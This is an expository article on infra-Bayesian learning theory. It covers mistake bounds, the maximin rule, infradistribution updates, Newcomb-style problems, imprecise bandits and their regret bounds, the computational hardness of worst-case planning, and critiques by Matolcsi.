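In one of Kosoy's examples, the best mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee over N rounds grows in proportion to √N. There are infinitely many numbered doors. One is always locked, while each of the others may be locked or open on any visit. In each round the learner is shown a door and has to predict its possible states. If it always answers "locked or open", it is wrong on every visit to the special door. If it instead switches to "locked" for any door it has found locked 100 times and never open, it makes at most 100 mistakes on the special door over 10,000 rounds. Each of the other doors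 can cause only one mistake, when it is found open after at least 100 visits, so there are at most 99 of these. The total is at most 199, and by Kosoy's lower bound no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

With 1,000 doors, every deterministic learner makes 999 mistakes on some sequence of a million visits. In ordinary online learning, where each situation has one correct answer, every class of 1,000 hypotheses has a learner that makes at most nine mistakes.

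Kosoy gives two algorithms for the general problem. The first makes the fewest possible mistakes but evaluates trees of possible futures in every round. The second assigns each hypothesis a weight and increases it whenever the learner's prediction included an outcome that the hypothesis rules out. It then predicts every outcome allowed by hypotheses with enough total weight. For a finite class, the second algorithm's number of mistakes grows at most as the square root of N times the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Both algorithms go through all the remaining hypotheses in every round, which is slow for a large class. Kosoy leaves open how to extend the results to hypotheses that predict sets of distributions.

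Learning is much easier if the learner has to name only one acceptable outcome, not the whole set. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with many correct answers, such as a mathematical problem with millions of valid written solutions. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and has to produce any correct answer to new ones. Each hypothesis is a marking scheme that determines which answers are correct. Joshi and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of schemes.

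*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) describes a similar bound for questions that arrive one at a time in any order. With R possible schemes, some learner makes at most log₂ R mistakes, even though nobody tells it whether its own answers are right. The following rule achieves this bound.

1. Give every scheme a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer that the schemes with the greatest total weight accept.
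3. After seeing the demonstrated answer, discard every scheme that rejects it. Double the weight of each remaining scheme that rejects the learner's answer.

After each mistake, the rule discards the schemes that accept only the learner's answer and doubles the weight of those that accept only the demonstrated one. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the first group weighs at least as much as the second, and the total weight never grows. The true scheme always survives, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes it weighs 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the initial total of R. With 1,000 schemes, the learner makes at most nine mistakes.

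*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) builds on the methods of Joshi and colleagues to construct a polynomial-time predictor. The complexity m of a sequence is the smallest number of statements that determine it. Each statement is either that one position holds a particular symbol or that two evenly spaced series of positions contain the same symbols. For example, "positions 1, 3, 5 and so on copy positions 0, 2, 4 and so on" is a single statement.

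On a sequence of n symbols, the predictor makes at most on the order of m log n mistakes. If a sequence of a million symbols repeats every ten symbols, m is at most 11, because ten statements give the first ten symbols and one describes the repetition. The bound is about 220 mistakes, up to a constant factor.

However, the statements must determine every symbol. If the odd-numbered bits are copies and the even-numbered ones are random, one statement describes all the copying, but the random bits require so many more statements that the bound becomes useless. The predictor is therefore guaranteed to do well only on sequences that are simple as a whole. Sleeping experts still give the better guarantee for predicting the copies in an otherwise unpredictable sequence.

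## How agents with limited resources act on incomplete models

A forecaster that learns from incomplete models still assigns a probability to every symbol, including those its models do not predict. An agent that bet on those symbols at the assigned probabilities could lose steadily. An agent can avoid this by following the maximin rule, which means finding the worst expected result the model allows for each plan and choosing the plan for which that result is best.

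Suppose the agent knows that each odd-numbered bit of the source copies the bit before it. Before each bit, the agent may bet 1 on the bit's value, winning or losing 1, or abstain. If it abstains on the even-numbered bits and bets on every copy, it wins exactly N over 2N bits, whatever the even-numbered bits are. No plan can guarantee more, because the model allows the even-numbered bits to be fair coin flips. In that case, bets on them gain nothing on average, and bets on the copies win at most N.

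The even-numbered bits could come from someone who predicts the agent's bets. An agent can't have a complete model of a world that contains it, partly because of the computation this would take. David Matolcsi gives another reason in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023): an agent that could look up its own predicted action could do the opposite.

Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy and Appel's theory of learning agents that use the maximin rule. They began publishing it in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy says the theory borrows from imprecise probability, whose main users had been decision theorists and economists.

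### Choosing for the worst case

Kosoy illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red as highly as one on black, but they value both bets less when the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability q of red explains this, because the two bets on the second urn would be worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars, which add up to $100, so they can't both be worth less than $50. Someone who allows every q from 0.4 to 0.6 and applies the maximin rule values each bet on the second urn at $40.

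Under this rule, a random choice can be better than any definite one. If an agent tosses a coin to decide which color to bet on, its expected payoff is ½ × 100q + ½ × 100(1 − q) = $50 for every q, as long as the urn's contents don't depend on the toss.

An infra-Bayesian agent can have several incomplete models M₁, M₂, … with prior weights w₁, w₂, …. It takes the worst case within each model but averages across models, so the value of a plan is

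Σ wᵢ × (worst expected reward under Mᵢ).

Suppose the agent gives the copying rule a weight of only 1% and the other 99% to a model in which anything can happen. Betting on the copies until the first loss wins N under the copying rule. Under the other model, the worst case is losing the first bet, for a result of −1. The plan's value is therefore 0.01N − 0.99, which is positive from N = 100. If the future is long enough, even a very pessimistic agent will test a promising rule, as long as the test can't do lasting damage.

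### Keeping to a plan after an observation

Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating a single one. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives $1. Otherwise, the agent learns only that it isn't yellow and must bet on red or black, where a correct bet also pays $1.

Before the draw, betting on black is the better plan. It pays if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 whatever the proportions. The plan to bet on red pays if the ball is red or yellow, which has probability only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls.

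The obvious way to update is to condition every distribution in the set on the news that the ball isn't yellow. The probability of black could then be as low as 0, because all 60 non-red balls might be yellow, while the probability of red is at least 1/3. The maximin rule now favors red, so the agent abandons its plan, even though it had expected to hear this news before betting.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping track of the rewards in the cases that didn't happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a version for finitely many outcomes. Each distribution μ becomes part of a pair (λμ, b), which gives a reward function f the value

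λE_μ[f] + b.

At the start, λ = 1 and b = 0. After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of λμ consistent with the observation and adds the expected reward from the rest to b. It then rescales the set so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1.

Let y be the probability of yellow, which lies between 0 and 2/3. After the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, red has weight 1/3, black has weight 2/3 − y, and b becomes y. Betting on red is now worth 1/3 + y, which could be as little as 1/3. Betting on black is worth (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3 whatever y is, so the agent still bets on black, as it had planned. If yellow had paid nothing, b would have stayed at 0, and the agent would have bet on red before and after learning that the ball wasn't yellow.

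This update, unlike Bayesian conditioning, depends on the rewards the agent would have received if the observation had been different. With a single distribution, the extra term is the same for every plan, so the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. The sets of pairs are called infradistributions. They generalize credal sets, which generalize probability distributions (nLab, *infra-Bayesianism*).

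Aryal and colleagues store only the corners of each set, because the update never creates new ones. The urn example has two corners, y = 0 and y = 2/3. The list can become very long for larger problems. The copying model for 20 pairs of bits has 2²⁰ corners, one for each sequence that obeys the rule, so an agent needs a more compact description.

### Environments that predict the agent

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open box containing $1. The closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An agent that plans for the worst-case contents of the closed box takes both boxes, because that guarantees $1 and taking only the closed box guarantees nothing. This reasoning ignores the link between the agent's choice and the prediction.

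An early infra-Bayesian construction restores the link by assigning infinite reward to every case where the prediction is wrong. The prediction is then always correct in the worst case, so taking one box is worth $10 and taking both is worth $1. One objection is that this builds in the desired answer, since one could just delete the impossible cases. Kosoy replies that later versions of the theory don't need the infinite reward, and that the important question is whether an agent can learn to do well when it faces such problems repeatedly. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that some standard learning methods may never reach the best policy in environments like these.

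Aryal and colleagues let the outcome depend directly on the agent's policy. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − α). Their agent consistently chose the better option both above and below α = 0.55, where the two are equal. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

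Kosoy doesn't expect agents to succeed in every problem of this kind. In some versions, the reward depends on what the agent would do after an observation that is impossible under the correct hypothesis. An agent that makes such an observation should reject the hypothesis, so Kosoy doesn't consider it irrational to fail in these versions.

### Regret against a guaranteed result

A learner starts without knowing which of its models is true. Its regret under a model is the best result any policy can guarantee under that model, minus the result the learner's own policy guarantees. A class of models is learnable if there is a single family of policies, one for each horizon, whose average regret per round approaches zero under every model in the class as the horizon grows.

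Suppose the agent has 1,000 candidate rules for predicting the odd-numbered bits, one of which is true. It can bet on the majority prediction of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Each lost bet eliminates at least half of these rules, so the agent loses at most nine times. Each loss leaves its total payoff 2 lower than a win would. Its total is therefore at least N − 18, and its regret is at most 18 however long the sequence is.

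In a bandit problem, the agent chooses one of several actions, or arms, in each round, and only what it has learned carries over to the next round. An infra-bandit assigns each arm a set of possible outcome distributions, from which an imaginary opponent may choose a different one in every round. Matolcsi shows that every class of infra-bandits with finitely many arms is learnable. The agent usually plays the arm with the highest average reward so far and tries the others less and less often.

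An opponent can mislead the learner into preferring a bad arm only by giving it high rewards for using that arm. Suppose the best arm guarantees a reward of 0.6 per round. Its long-run average then stays at about 0.6 or higher, so the learner prefers another arm only while that arm's average is at least as high. When the opponent stops giving high rewards, the bad arm's average falls and the learner abandons it.

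Kosoy also proved that an agent can learn models with finitely many hidden states if it can get from any state to any other with certainty, whatever the opponent does. Without such a condition, a class of models may be unlearnable. For example, one model might send the agent to heaven forever if its first move is left and to hell forever if it is right, while another does the reverse, so no policy does well under both. Classical learning theory has the same difficulty with irreversible mistakes, and infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to solve it.

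### Regret bounds for partly unpredictable outcomes

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy goes beyond learnability and proves explicit bounds on how quickly regret falls, for problems that may have infinitely many arms. One of her examples concerns the traffic lights at two intersections. Residents of a neighborhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, and each route crosses a third road at a different intersection. The expected total number of trips from the neighborhood is fixed but unknown. The split between beach and cinema varies unpredictably with the weather, the films and the traffic lights.

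The aim is to minimize total waiting time. A light that is red for 30 seconds in every minute delays each driver by 7.5 seconds on average, because half the drivers wait an average of 15 seconds. If beach drivers get long green lights and cinema drivers get short ones, total waiting time is high whenever everyone goes to the cinema. The maximin solution therefore gives both intersections the same settings. The unknown traffic volumes determine how much green time the third road should get.

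Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, learns from the traffic on each road as well as from the waiting times. It belongs to a family of algorithms that try whatever looks best under an optimistic estimate. The agent either does well or, when the estimate is too optimistic, gains information that corrects it. In the traffic example, total regret over N days grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring these factors, the average daily regret after 10,000 days is a tenth of the average after 100 days.

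The usual bandit theories don't cover this example. Stochastic bandits require each arm to have a fixed expected reward, but here the split between beach and cinema keeps changing. Adversarial bandits allow rewards to change arbitrarily over time, but if there are infinitely many arms, rewards must vary regularly from one arm to the next. That may not hold here, because drivers might change their habits abruptly when a red light exceeds a certain length. Kosoy requires regularity only in the constraints on the average outcome. Here the constraint is that the expected numbers of trips to the beach and the cinema add up to a constant.

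Kosoy's guarantee is weaker than that of an adversarial bandit algorithm, because her algorithm's regret is measured against the best guaranteed result rather than the best single arm in hindsight. Adversarial algorithms achieve regret proportional to √N when there are finitely many arms, so her theory is most useful for infinite sets of arms. It also gives better bounds for some finite games, where regret can grow as slowly as ln N if the best strategy beats the alternatives by a clear margin.

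Appel and Kosoy measure the difficulty of a more general class of problems with a decision-estimation coefficient. The agent has an estimate of the environment and chooses the probabilities with which it takes each action. An opponent then looks for a model in which a much better result can be guaranteed, but which is hard to distinguish from the estimate using those actions. The coefficient is the largest gain the agent could miss in this way with the best choice of probabilities. If the coefficient is small, the agent either does nearly as well as possible or quickly learns that its estimate is wrong.

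In the "fuzzy" version, the opponent chooses a weighted mixture of models whose average squared distance from the estimate is at most ε². A model with a squared distance of 2ε² can have a weight of 1/2, so half of its missed gain counts. This gives useful bounds even for models slightly too far from the estimate to be mistaken for it.

### Experiments with a dangerous arm

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four ordinary bandits.

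In another test, the agent knew only that one arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change in every round, so past rewards did not help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, this is 0.3 less per round than the first arm would give. A Bayesian who is certain that the first arm is better could lose out on 0.5 per round. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

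In the most informative experiment, the agent chose between two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the arm with the more frequent reward also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent took the worst case over safe and risky worlds but had an ordinary prior over which arm gave the reward more often. The Bayesian agents had priors over both. In the table, the Bayesian agents always chose the arm with the highest expected reward, and regret is the expected shortfall in reward compared with someone who knows the true world.

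| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A Bayesian agent that had the wrong prior and used Thompson sampling, choosing arms partly at random according to its beliefs, did hardly better. Its catastrophe rate was 64.5% and its median regret was 595.2.

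The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. At that rate, the trapped arm loses an average of 9.3 per pull, 9.6 worse than the other arm. In mostly safe worlds, a median regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds.

With these figures, the prior had to be badly wrong for the Bayesian agent to fall into the trap. If q is the probability it assigns to the world being risky, the better-paying arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10q, which exceeds 0.3 only if q is below 4%. A Bayesian with a prior of 50% would probably have avoided the trap too. The experiment is good evidence that maximin protects an agent from a very overconfident prior, but it doesn't show that a cautious Bayesian would do worse than maximin.

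Aryal and colleagues describe the agent as a proof of concept. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no changing states. They also note that its regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, unlike those in Kosoy's bandit theory.

### When an agent can compute the worst case

Kosoy says her bandit results concern the amount of data and that the computational complexity of the problem also deserves study. The simple rule for infra-bandits is fast if there are few arms, but Matolcsi notes that finding the policy with the least average regret under a given prior is usually intractable. Even with a known model, computing the worst case can be hard.

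Robust Markov decision processes make it possible to see where the difficulty starts. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a robust one, they determine only a set of possible distributions, P(s, a). If the opponent may choose from each set independently of its other choices, the agent can work backward from the last step:

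V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + V′(s′)],

where r is the reward and V′ is the guaranteed value one step later. If linear inequalities define the sets, each minimum is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. With 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, there are 25,000 of these small programs to solve. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods of this kind in 2005.

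The problem becomes NP-hard if the same unknown quantity affects several states, as when ice makes every road in a region more slippery. A short proof again uses satisfiability, starting with a formula of m clauses, each an OR of three different variables or their negations. For each variable xᵢ, let θᵢ be an unknown number between 0 and 1. The following process involves no decisions.

1. Pick one of the clauses at random.
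2. Go through its three parts in turn. At a part xᵢ, stop with probability θᵢ. At a part "not xᵢ", stop with probability 1 − θᵢ.
3. Pay a reward of 1 if the process gets through all three parts, and 0 if it stops.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the opponent can set θᵢ to 1 for true variables and 0 for false ones. The process then always stops, so the worst expected reward is 0. The reward is linear in each θᵢ separately, so it reaches its minimum at some choice where every θᵢ is 0 or 1. If no assignment satisfies the formula, every such choice leaves some clause unsatisfied, and the worst expected reward is at least 1/m. A fast algorithm for computing the worst case would therefore decide satisfiability.

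If the opponent could choose a new θᵢ at every state, the calculation would be easy, but the answer would always be 0, even for formulas with no solution. Treating linked uncertainties as independent can therefore make planning fast but too pessimistic.

Matolcsi defines infra-Bayesian models with states so that the opponent makes a new choice each round from a set that depends only on the current state and action. An agent that can see the state can therefore plan by working backward, but planning is PSPACE-hard when the state is hidden, even if all the probabilities are known.

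Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. Suppose the bits come in blocks of 101, and the last bit of each block is the parity of a secret subset of the first 100, with 10% noise. There are 2¹⁰⁰ models, one for each subset, and they do not constrain the first 100 bits. An agent that knew the subset could earn 0.8 per block by betting on the last bit. With unlimited time, a learner can approach these earnings after a moderate number of blocks, so the class is learnable. But the first 100 bits may be coin flips, and then the agent has to learn parity with noise. If that is as hard as it seems, a polynomial-time agent earns almost nothing when the blocks are long.

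### Uncertainty about computations

An incomplete model can also leave the result of a calculation open. In the bet on the number plate, an agent whose model leaves it completely open whether the number is prime refuses the bet, because it would lose in the worst case. If the model adds that between 20% and 30% of similar numbers are prime, the ten-to-one bet gains on average at least 0.2 × $10 − 0.8 × $1 = $1.20 for each dollar staked.

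Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) proposes a general theory of such uncertainty. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of joint distributions over the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The agent uses the hypothesis to infer which programs, including its own, the world is running. In 2023 Kosoy proposed a language for stating hypotheses about computations. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* lists both proposals and her 2023 account of the learning-theoretic agenda, a broader research program on AI alignment.

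Most of this is still a research program. The learnability results and regret bounds are theorems, but they don't cover agents that are uncertain about computations and must also act in polynomial time. The proofs in the 2021 proposal concern the properties of its formal definitions. The introduction to the original sequence describes applications to multiple agents and to agents that reason about themselves as more speculative.

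Under the 2021 theory's monotonicity principle, an agent can never prefer that fewer programs run. For example, it can't regard a program that simulates suffering as worse than no program. Even some sympathetic readers reject this consequence. Matolcsi argued in 2023 that infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to the monotonicity principle and that this is a problem.

### Unexplained good luck

Matolcsi shows that a guarantee for the worst case does not cover every milder case. In a version of his example, each round brings either a windfall of 3 or nothing, whatever the agent does. The agent also earns 1 if it acts sensibly and 0 if it acts foolishly. Its policy is to act foolishly as long as a windfall comes in exactly every second round, and to act sensibly forever once the pattern breaks.

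This policy has low regret under every infra-bandit. If the model allows the opponent to withhold all windfalls, that is the worst case, because keeping up the pattern would give even a foolish agent 1.5 per round. The agent then soon acts sensibly and earns 1 per round. If the model requires at least some chance of a windfall in every round, the pattern almost certainly breaks, and the agent again ends up acting sensibly. But if windfalls do come in every second round, the agent acts foolishly forever. This mistake doesn't count as regret under any of its models, because the pattern isn't the worst case in any of them.

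An incomplete model can prevent such mistakes. Suppose windfalls come in exactly the rounds whose number is divisible by the square of a prime, about 39% of them, and the agent acts foolishly while this pattern lasts. A simple model requires windfalls in rounds divisible by 4 or 9, a third of the total, but allows them in others. Under this model, an opponent could imitate the full pattern by giving extra windfalls in about 6% of rounds. The opponent would give away an extra 0.18 per round and make the agent lose 1. The agent's policy therefore has high regret under the simple model, so a learner with that model in its class can't follow it.

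Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesianism gives somewhat better guarantees than classical theory but probably needs a very broad class of detailed models. He considers adding models in which events outside the agent's understanding do no more than a certain amount of harm on average. If a model fixes the period over which this harm is averaged, ever longer runs of good and bad luck would refute it. If the period is instead the agent's whole life, the agent can't test the model in time to benefit from it, and the class may no longer be learnable.

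Another objection is that adversarial bandit algorithms can already achieve low regret by treating each policy as an arm. Kosoy replies that this is trial and error that ignores regularities in the environment. The number of policies also grows extremely quickly. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to choose between two actions based on the last ten bits.

For pure prediction, a Bayesian with a broad enough prior may not need incomplete models. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence has the same value and the other bits are arbitrary, perhaps even uncomputable. Matolcsi reports that Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff's predictor, which is itself uncomputable, eventually assigns a probability close to 1 to the correct value of each even-numbered bit. When Matolcsi wrote, it was not known whether the predictor also learns the right probability when the even-numbered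 bits are only usually the same.
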